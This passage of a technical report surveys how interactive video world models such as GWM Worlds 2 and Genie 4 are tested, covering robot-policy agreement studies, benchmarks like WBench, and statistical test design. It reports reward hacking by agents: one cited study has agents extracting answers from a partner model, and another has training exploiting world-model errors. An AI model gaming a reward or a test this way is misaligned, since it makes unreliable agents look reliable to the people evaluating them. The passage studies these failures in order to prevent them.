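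The closest published parallel comes from text games. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) trained agents on tasks such as guessing a city, with a second language model playing the other side. Sometimes the agent asked for the answer and the other model gave it away. The researchers used a separate language model as a judge to catch such cases, but 3 of 200 randomly chosen successes (1.5%) were still false, and they consider the problem impossible to remove completely. A video model would be even less likely to refuse such a request, because it normally does what the text says.

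### Agreement with real robots

Robotics researchers have tested generated worlds far more thoroughly than Runway has tested GWM Worlds 2, partly because they can run the same policy on a real robot. Runway offers GWM Robotics for this kind of evaluation. The models in these studies usually take robot movements as input rather than text actions, so the results don't transfer directly to GWM Worlds 2, but the studies show how well the method can work.

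Two measures of agreement are common. The Pearson correlation is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. It ignores the actual level. If three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in reality, predictions of 10%, 25% and 40% have a perfect correlation, although each is half the true value. The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), looks only at the order:

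$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\; v_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 50% and 60% gives a violation of 0.10, so misordering policies with similar success rates produces only a small violation.

Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras on a two-armed robot would show. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of a robot policy attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged the eight-second generated videos. The predicted success rates ranked the policies accurately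 but were lower than the real ones.

The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect its performance least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation across these conditions was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. Both figures are based on only a handful of conditions and one policy.

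In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report closer agreement for their model, HF-WM. They used six policies from a public leaderboard, with the same 90 sessions for each, and had GPT-5 judge the generated videos. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an MMRV of 0.002.

| | Veo simulator | HF-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 8, of which 5 also faced changed scenes | 6 |
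| Real tests | More than 1,600 trials | 540 (90 sessions for each policy) |
| Does the policy react to generated frames? | Yes | No |
| Judge of the generated videos | People | GPT-5 |
| Correlation | 0.86, across kinds of scene change | 0.983, across policies |
| MMRV | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The higher correlation is uncertain because it covers only six policies, however many sessions each one has. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 0.998. Also, HF-WM received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to respond to a generated frame. If those actions came from the real sessions, they contain hints about the outcome. For instance, a robot that missed its grip may reach for the object again.

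### Right score, wrong reason

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the full loop and found much less favourable results. It ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks, with 50 attempts per policy and task, in a conventional physics simulator and in seven world models. The correlation between success rates in the simulator and in each world model ranged from −0.31 to 0.60. The simulator's success rates correlated at 0.94 with those from a rerun, so chance variation can't explain the gap.

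These figures aren't directly comparable with HF-WM's because HF-WM wasn't among the seven models, the main reference here was a simulator rather than a real robot, and the team calculated a correlation for each task before averaging. Three of the five policies were also versions of one system trained on different amounts of data, which makes them harder to rank than six unrelated policies. Still, the simulator could reliably distinguish them, unlike the world models.

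Zhang and colleagues also checked whether policies failed for the same reasons in the simulator and in world models. When arranging blocks by size in the simulator, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, it failed while grasping the block in 6% of attempts and while placing it in 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing when the policy's main weakness was grasping.

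The models also tended to miss sudden drops in reliability. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted that the policy would do better, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 pairs of conditions that differed only slightly, the models understated the change in success rate in 95% of comparisons. This is the most worrying kind of error in a safety test, because it makes an agent look reliable in conditions where it fails.

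Several studies trace such errors to world models' tendency to predict success. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations and executed them to see which failed. A model with ordinary further training still predicted success for about 80% of 484 verified failures in simulation. When the team added verified failures and altered actions that still succeeded to the training data, the figure fell to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run.

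When a physical robot arm failed to move a cup, the model still generated an outcome that looked more like success than failure in 27 of 30 attempts. After the same remedy, this fell to 10 of 30 in one version of the model and 12 of 30 in another.

A model can also avoid false successes by predicting failure almost every time. On one group of longer tasks, the model in Xu and colleagues' study predicted success for only 2.5% of failed attempts, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successful ones. An evaluation therefore has to include both successful and failed attempts.

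*DreamTrue* (2026) illustrates how this optimism affects scores. It compared generated and simulated outcomes for four policies on three tasks. The best-fit line for the older model was $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true success rate and $y$ is the predicted rate. A policy that never succeeded would therefore score about 9%, because the model sometimes showed failed grasps as successful. Veo underestimated success instead, so users can't apply the same correction to every world model.

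The judge also introduces errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared an automatic judge with people on about 100 generated videos, and the judge scored them about one point higher on average. The world model itself failed mainly when the robot touched objects. Sword fights and ball throws depend on contact, which the flag test largely avoids.

### Training in generated worlds

Training repeats the same loop many times. A judge scores each of the agent's attempts at a task, and an algorithm makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, needs far more attempts than most developers can afford to run on real machines.

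Training agents in generated worlds can work well. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning from recorded data alone. It learned from recorded gameplay and practice inside a world model, without playing the real game during training.

Results on real robots are also encouraging. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a robot policy in a video world model, with GPT-4o deciding whether each attempt had succeeded. They then ran it on real robots, with 50 trials per task, and compared it with the policy they had started from and with one trained in a conventional simulator:

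| Task | Starting policy | Trained in a simulator | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the aubergine in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the aubergine in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The two kinds of training also used different reward rules, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the world model. Both produced large gains over the starting policy. Extra training on a single scene, starting from one image of it, raised the success rate for closing the drawer to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at the other tasks.

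The evidence is weaker for open-ended worlds like Runway's. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind tried its game-playing agent in worlds generated by Genie 3, but evaluated it only qualitatively. GWM Worlds 2 would also be slow for training at the speed Runway demonstrates. A single session would need almost 56 hours to run ten thousand attempts of 20 seconds each.

### Agents that exploit a model's errors

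Errors in a world model matter more when training an agent than when testing one. An agent being tested may run into an error by accident, but a training algorithm rewards whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because of an error.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem precisely. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

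$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

Suppose a low wall stood between Runway's robot and the red flag. With proper physics, policy $\pi$, which walks round the wall, would succeed 80% of the time, while policy $\pi'$, which walks straight into it, would always fail. If the video model often blurs the wall and lets the robot through, $\pi'$ might score 95% in the generated world and $\pi$ only 75%, so training there would teach the robot to walk into walls.

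The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the model ranks all the policies in their real-world order or gives them all the same score. The proof doesn't establish how bad the reversals are or whether training will lead to them. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without meeting a reversal of at least a chosen size.

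This is also why a high correlation in a test doesn't show that a model is safe to train in. Training is meant to produce unfamiliar policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that agreement depends on the policies compared, and that a model may rank familiar policies correctly but misjudge one that exploits a flaw in the model.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a generated grasp that succeeds where the real one fails. They use three remedies for such errors. They make the world model more stable, partly by keeping the first frame available, as GWM Worlds 2 does. They start many practice attempts close to the difficult moment, so that fewer errors build up before it. After a first round of training, they also run the improved policy in the target environment and use the new attempts to update the world model.

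In 30 real trials per task, the average success rate across three tasks rose from 51% to 80% on one robot arm and from 16% to 29% on another. An earlier method without these remedies reached 65% and 19%, so the remedies evidently help, though the second arm still failed in most trials.

### What would justify relying on a generated test

How much a generated world needs to be trusted depends on what the result is for. Looking for possible weaknesses requires the least trust, because people can check each one afterwards. Google DeepMind's team used its Veo simulator this way. In one generated scene, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt the scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. If a search like this finds no problems, there may still be some.

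Using the model to choose between agents requires evidence that it ranks similar agents correctly on similar tasks. For the flag test, Runway could build the same scene in a game engine and run several agents in both versions. The agents should include some bad ones, and the scenes should include walls, moved flags and flags out of reach. Each scene needs repeated runs in the game engine too, as in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, to show how much results vary by chance. The agents would need a fixed set of actions that never name the goal, and the judge should see only the video, not the text actions.

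Visual quality is poor evidence that a model will pass such a test. Ma and colleagues joined 324,000 generated segments into long attempts at robot tasks and found that following actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than short-term visual realism.

If a generated test is used to predict how often an agent will succeed, the predicted rate must also be accurate. An agent trained in a generated world needs a fresh test outside it, because part of its score inside may come from exploiting that world's errors. Sharma and colleagues recommend rigorous safety checks before such an agent is used where mistakes could be dangerous.

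The standard is lower for an agent that will only ever act inside GWM Worlds 2, such as a computer-controlled opponent in a game, because the generated world doesn't have to match an outside reality. Developers would still need to run enough trials and prevent the opponent from winning by writing "the player loses".

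## Testing a live world model and comparing it with others

The public evidence on how well GWM Worlds 2 works is still the clips in Runway's announcement, some of which use actions written in advance. Runway lists the model among its research papers, but the "Read Paper" link leads to the same announcement, which has no scores. People outside Runway can't run the model without the company's help, and no independent test seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

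A good clip shows that a model can do something at least once. It says little about how often, because Runway doesn't report how many attempts it made. If a model gets a scene right with probability $p$, the chance of at least one good clip in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one good clip in ten attempts, and viewers couldn't tell that clip from one made by a model that almost always succeeds.

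Runway shows a timeline of 21 actions under the clip in which an agent controls an adventurer and a castle, so viewers can check each action against the picture. But Runway picked the clip, so the result would probably be better than the model's average.

### A test procedure for GWM Worlds 2

An outside team with access could learn much more in a few days. It would need to choose the worlds, actions and pass marks before generating anything, run each world several times, and count every run, including failures. The table shows one way to do this.

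| Aspect | Procedure | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following actions | Send actions from a fixed list at random moments | Share that the right subject completes | The wrong subject acts, or the event is just as common when nobody asks for it |
| Returning to a place | Look away for 1 to 60 seconds, then look back | Share of listed objects that are unchanged | Objects vanish, change or move |
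| Quality over time | Repeat the same slow walk for at least ten minutes | Picture and sound scores for each minute | Scores fall steadily, or the scene stops moving |
| Physical plausibility | Drop, pour and push things | Fall times, plus yes-or-no questions about each scene | Objects pass through each other, or a change in the laws has no effect |
| Sound synchronization | Generate knocks, footsteps and short conversations | Time between visible contact and the start of the sound | Late or missing sounds, or speech from the wrong mouth |
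| Delay | Film the keyboard and the screen together | Median and 95th percentile of the time from key press to visible change | More than half a second, or very uneven times |

A test of whether the model follows actions needs some runs without the action. Suppose a rider jumps in 80% of runs with the instruction "The rider jumps the bike" and in 30% of runs without it. The instruction then raises the rate by only 50 percentage points. The person judging the video shouldn't know which action the tester sent, because people tend to see what they expect. Runway's flag test had no such control.

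The memory test should use a place that the first frame doesn't show, because GWM Worlds 2 keeps that frame available for the whole session. The tester could turn towards a bookcase, list what is on it, turn away and come back after 1, 5, 15 or 60 seconds. If the bookcase matches the list much less closely after 5 seconds than after 1, the sliding window probably ends between those times. Some mismatches will come from inaccurate steering, so the tester should estimate the camera's position with software and separately report any runs in which the camera didn't return to the same spot.

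Measured picture quality depends on the scene as well as the model. A foggy field gets a lower sharpness score than a brick wall, so if a player walked from a town into fog, the lower score would look like drift. Repeating the same route avoids this problem. The tester should also measure how much the picture moves, because a video that has frozen into a sharp still image can score very well on quality.

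Gravity is easy to test by timing a fall. A ball dropped from 1.25 metres takes about half a second to land, or 12 frames. With one sixth of Earth's gravity, it would take about 30 frames. The exact height in a generated scene is unknown, but the fall should take about 2.4 times as long under the weaker gravity whatever the height is. If the tester changes only the law in the genesis prompt and the ball still lands after 12 frames, the model is not applying that law and is reproducing the kind of fall seen in ordinary video.

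A knock on a door is a better test than rain of whether sound and picture are in sync, because it has a clear start. The picture changes only every 42 milliseconds, so the moment of contact is uncertain by about that much, and averaging over many knocks reduces the error. Recording the stream both as it leaves the server and as it plays on the user's computer helps locate any delay. If the sound is late only on the user's computer, the problem is in the streaming or playback, not the model.

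Measuring delay requires an action with an abrupt effect, such as "The lamp goes out", because it is hard to tell exactly when a character starts to walk. A phone that films at 240 frames per second can time the delay to about 4 milliseconds. The tester should press the key at random moments. On a steady connection, the spread of the results would also give some indication of how many frames the model generates per step, because longer steps make the delay vary more.

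### How many actions are enough

Suppose a tester sends 100 actions and the model carries out 80. The true success rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 80%, and Wilson's formula gives a range for it:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of actions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 100$, the formula gives (0.819 ± 0.081) / 1.038, or about 71% to 87%. With 320 successes in 400 actions, the interval would narrow to 76% to 84%.

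The number of actions tested matters most when comparing two models. If one model carried out 80 of 100 actions and a rival carried out 70, the difference would be 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 12, so the test couldn't establish which model was better. With 400 actions each, the margin would be 6 points, and the same difference would be convincing.

The formula also assumes that the actions are independent, which they aren't if many come from the same session. When a character's legs have merged into one, every later instruction to walk will probably fail. If the 100 actions come from five sessions of 20, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between actions in the same session, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 100 actions then give only as much information as about 34 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 64% and 90%. The tester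 would therefore learn more from twenty short sessions than from five long ones, except about drift.

### WBench

Several research teams have built standard tests for interactive world models, and *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is among the broadest. It contains 289 test cases with 1,058 instructions in total. Each case has a first image, a description of the scene and its main subject, and two to nine instructions. One case starts with a person on a snowy mountain. The model has to move the view forward, make the person jump, bring in a helicopter, and then switch to the view from its cockpit.

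The benchmark has four kinds of instruction: navigation, actions by the subject, changes to the surroundings, and switches of viewpoint. Each navigation instruction exists as a sentence, a camera path and a key press, so models with different controls can attempt the same task. Models without text control attempt only the 158 navigation cases.

The scoring is automatic and combines 22 measures. To score navigation, software estimates the camera's path from the video and compares it with the requested one. For actions and changes to the surroundings, a vision-language model answers five yes-or-no questions: whether anything changed, whether the requested event happened, whether it finished, whether the details were right, and whether the video was free of anything odd. Switches of viewpoint are harder to pass because they must meet three conditions to earn any credit. For physics, the vision-language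 model assesses the scene's general plausibility, then whichever of seven topics apply, such as liquids, collisions and reflections.

Ying and colleagues tested 20 models, though not GWM Worlds 2, which Runway announced about four months later. On the navigation cases, with a maximum of 100, the results for three live systems and the best model in each category were:

| Category | Best of 20 | LingBot-World | Matrix-Game 3.0 | Genie 3 |
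|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | Seedance 1.5, 82.1 | 78.9 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| Keeping to the described scene and subject | Wan 2.7, 91.4 | 72.6 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Navigation | HY-World 1.5, 87.5 | 79.8 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| Consistency | LingBot-World, 89.9 | 89.9 | 74.5 | 82.6 |
| Physics | Wan 2.7, 71.8 | 71.2 | 59.4 | 65.7 |

Seedance and Wan are ordinary video generators. For each new instruction, they generate another clip starting from the last frame of the previous one, so they don't have to respond to a player in real time. Only text-driven models attempted the other kinds of instruction. Wan 2.7 scored highest for changes to the surroundings (84.0) and Kling 3.0 for actions by the subject (85.6). The two tied for the highest score on viewpoint switches, at only 55.0.

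Navigation scores had almost no correlation with video quality across the 20 models (−0.12), so attractive clips are weak evidence of good control. Physics scores did correlate with video quality (0.84). Navigation scores fell by 33 points between the first instruction and the fourth or later ones, because errors in position add up, while scores for actions by the subject fell by only 9 points.

Some of the high consistency scores are misleading. In one measure, the camera turns away and back, and software compares the view after it returns with the first frame. A model that barely moves the camera can score well without any memory of the scene. Ying and colleagues calculated a second version that lowers the score if the view changed little. LingBot-World's score fell from 92.7 to 67.1, while HY-World 1.5's fell only from 90.6 to 84.9.

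Even the stricter version would overstate GWM Worlds 2's memory, because it compares the returning view with the first frame, the only picture of the world that the model always keeps. A high score would show that the model can use that frame, but not that it retains the room behind the camera. Switching viewpoints could also be difficult, because WorldPrompt sets the camera perspective as a rule for the whole session. Otherwise, GWM Worlds 2 suits the benchmark well. It accepts text as well as camera movement, so it could attempt the tasks that most live models had to skip.

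To check the automatic scores, Ying and colleagues asked 400 people to compare pairs of videos without knowing which models had made them. The comparisons covered ten aspects, with four to six models in each. The team then ranked the models by how often people preferred them and compared this with the automatic ranking, using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. All ten correlations were at least 0.94, and four were exactly 1. With six models, swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking gives a correlation of 0.943, so if there were no ties, each automatic ranking had at most one neighbouring pair in the wrong order.

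That is good agreement, but ranking four models is an easy test. There are only 24 possible rankings, so a random one would match people's perfectly about 4% of the time. Models that differ a lot are also easier to rank than similar ones. A measure can even rank models correctly while often misjudging individual videos, because many of the mistakes cancel out in the average.

WBench does not measure sound or delay, and it lists real-time evaluation as future work. *iWorld-Bench* (2026), which tests 14 interactive world models and their base models on six types of task, lists both real-time evaluation and tests of consistency over long sessions as future work.

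### Measuring timing and longer runs

Gao and colleagues come closer to testing live control in their evaluation of Mix Forcing. They wrote 32 cases in which the text prompt changes three to five times while the video continues. A vision-language model gives one point for each event that clearly happens and half a point for one that is recognizable but incomplete. It also records when each event first becomes visible.

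In a separate test, the team used SANA-WM-Bench's 60-second videos to compare picture quality in the first and last ten seconds. The table shows results from both tests, using the simpler of SANA-WM-Bench's two sets of camera paths. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Events completed | Visible within 1.0 s | Visible within 1.5 s | Picture quality, first 10 s | Picture quality, last 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
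| Mix Forcing | 94.4 | 88.9 | 96.8 | 68.6 | 64.9 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | 86.5 | 38.1 | 87.3 | 63.2 | 52.0 |
| EchoWM | 45.2 | 5.6 | 26.2 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |

LingBot-World-Fast looks slow with a limit of one second and quick with a limit of one and a half, so a tester should publish the full range of response times, not just the result for one cut-off. These times are measured in seconds of video, so an event that appears 24 frames after the prompt at 24 frames per second has a response time of one second, even if the computer took a minute to generate those frames. For a live model, a tester would need both this measure and the filmed key press.

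Matrix-Game 3.0 probably scored zero because players control it by keyboard and mouse. But its picture quality hardly changed over the minute, while LingBot-World-Fast's fell by 11 points. EchoWM's low event score fits its training, whose later stages focused on camera movement.

Steering was poor for every model on these longer videos. Even the lowest average rotation error was 0.888 radians, or about 51 degrees. LingBot-World-Fast's was about 113 degrees, worse than the 90 degrees expected from a camera turning left and right at random. Some of the error may come from the software that estimates the camera's direction, since direction is harder to estimate when the picture is blurred.

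Gao and colleagues also generated hour-long videos with their own model. Average quality was 71.0 in the first five minutes and 69.3 in the last five, and it never fell below 67.3. This is encouraging for sessions with no set length, because it shows that a model can avoid severe visual decay for an hour. But their example moves through canals, a boiler room and a view from orbit, and the quality score doesn't measure whether a place stays the same after the camera looks away.

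These are the developers' own tests, and their model leads on most of them. The 32 cases also use prompts in the format the model was trained on. On WBench, which uses a different prompt format, Mix Forcing scored best of the six models compared for quality and setting but came third for navigation, behind HY-WorldPlay and EchoWM.

Rerunning a published benchmark can also change the scores. Matrix-Game 3.0 scored 83.5 for navigation when WBench's own team tested it and 82.5 when Gao and colleagues did, but its scores for the attractiveness of the picture were 46.4 and 57.7. EchoWM scored 79.4 for keeping to the setting in its developers' test and 74.8 in Gao and colleagues' test. Differences in settings or model versions could explain such gaps, so a lead of two or three points in a published table is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

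### Asking people which system is better

Runway's comparison of Solaris with interfaces coded by Claude Opus 5 shows how a human test could work. In each of 30 interactions, Alaluf and colleagues gave both systems the same starting image and the same request. The 250 participants answered two questions about each pair of results they saw:

| Question | Solaris | Coded interface | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
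| Which follows the instruction better? | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Which behaves more naturally within the scene? | 72% | 21% | 7% |

Asking the questions separately was a good choice. A coded interface can do well on the first and badly on the second if it moves an object exactly as requested but leaves the rest of the picture still. GWM Worlds 2 might have the opposite problem, such as a sword stroke that looks natural but starts too late or comes from the wrong character.

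The 62% is less certain than it would be if the nearly 7,500 comparisons were independent, because they cover only 30 interactions. If the interactions were all alike, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point. If participants all agreed about each interaction, and results differed only from one interaction to another, it would be about 17 points, because the study would in effect have 30 observations. The actual margin is somewhere in between. Adding interactions would have reduced the uncertainty more than adding participants.

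Runway chose the tasks, and that choice also matters. In one of the two comparisons illustrated in the paper, the camera moves from a lighthouse balcony down to waves on the rocks. This is normal work for a video model but very hard to code from a single picture. The study therefore supports Solaris for scenes of this kind, but offers little evidence about tasks like filling in a form. It also provides no evidence of how Solaris compares with another world model.

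A comparison of GWM Worlds 2 with another system should let people play, because they can't feel the delay between their own key press and the result by watching a recording. Each participant could try both systems in the same world, with the names hidden and the order random, and say which followed instructions better, which looked more natural and which responded faster. In their study of 318 comparisons, Gao and colleagues hid the names and randomized which video was on the left. Ideally, someone other than Runway would choose the worlds.

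### The main rivals

The details in the next table come from developers' statements or other descriptions of each system, not from measurements. A dash means that the detail is missing from this comparison, but the system may still have the feature.

| System | Resolution and frame rate | Sound | Controls | Stated memory or duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWM Worlds 2 | 720p, 24 per second | Yes | Text actions and camera | No set length; imperfect long-term memory | Contact form |
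| Genie 4 | — | Yes | Live text and camera | A few minutes | Trusted testers |
| Odyssey-2 Pro | 720p, up to about 22 per second | — | Text prompts and actions | Minutes | Developer tools |
| Atlas (World Labs) | Clips at up to 1440p | — | Camera | Clips of up to one minute, consistent in 3D | Web tools and a developer interface |
| LingBot-World | — | — | Camera; the Fast version also takes new text | — | Open source |
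| Matrix-Game 3.0 | — | — | Keyboard and mouse | Explicit memory for long sessions | Open source |
| EchoWM | 720p | Yes | Camera and text | Sliding window | Open model |

Google's Genie 4 is the closest rival. It came out on 28 October 2026, eight weeks after GWM Worlds 2, and is Google's first real-time world model to generate its own sound, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. Users can add characters, change the weather or describe an event while the world is running. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists no resolution or frame rate, but the previous model, Genie 3, already matched GWM Worlds 2 in both.

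Runway leaves the harness to outside developers, while Google uses its Gemini models to interpret prompts and plan what happens next. In one robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes the steps of a task and sends them as captions to Genie 4 while it generates the video, much as a harness would send text actions to GWM Worlds 2.

Google DeepMind is more specific than Runway about where its model, Genie 4, fails. Objects can change or drift, especially in long sessions, after several complicated prompts, or when the user moves around a lot. Google also says that sound needs to be more accurate and that interactions between several independent characters remain difficult. Genie 4 supports a few minutes of continuous interaction. Runway sets no such limit, but nobody has published how good its model's picture is after five minutes.

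World Labs offers something more like a set of 3D tools than a game. Its *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that turns one or more images into video along a chosen camera path at 1440p, the highest resolution in the table. The model can also produce explicit 3D scenes, which creators can edit or convert for use in games. World Labs announced Atlas on 1 September and released it on 12 November. A week before the release, it introduced a real-time version called Frameboy, which may not reach 1440p.

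The figures for Odyssey-2 Pro are less reliable because they come from *Odyssey-2 Pro*, an undated entry in a software directory, and Odyssey may have released a newer model since. The entry describes tools that let developers add a live video stream to an application with fewer than ten lines of code, which would make the model much easier to access than Runway's.

Resolution and frame rate are the easiest measures to compare and probably the least useful. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels whether it shows individual leaves or a green blur, and a model can produce 24 frames per second while failing to follow half of the player's instructions.

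Most of the systems with published scores are open ones, because anybody can run them. Scores for closed systems lag behind new releases. WBench covers Genie 3 but not Genie 4, and LingBot-World has also had a second version since. Ying and colleagues were still able to test Genie 3 through its website, without access to the model itself, and an outside team could test GWM Worlds 2 the same way if Runway opened its demo to the public.
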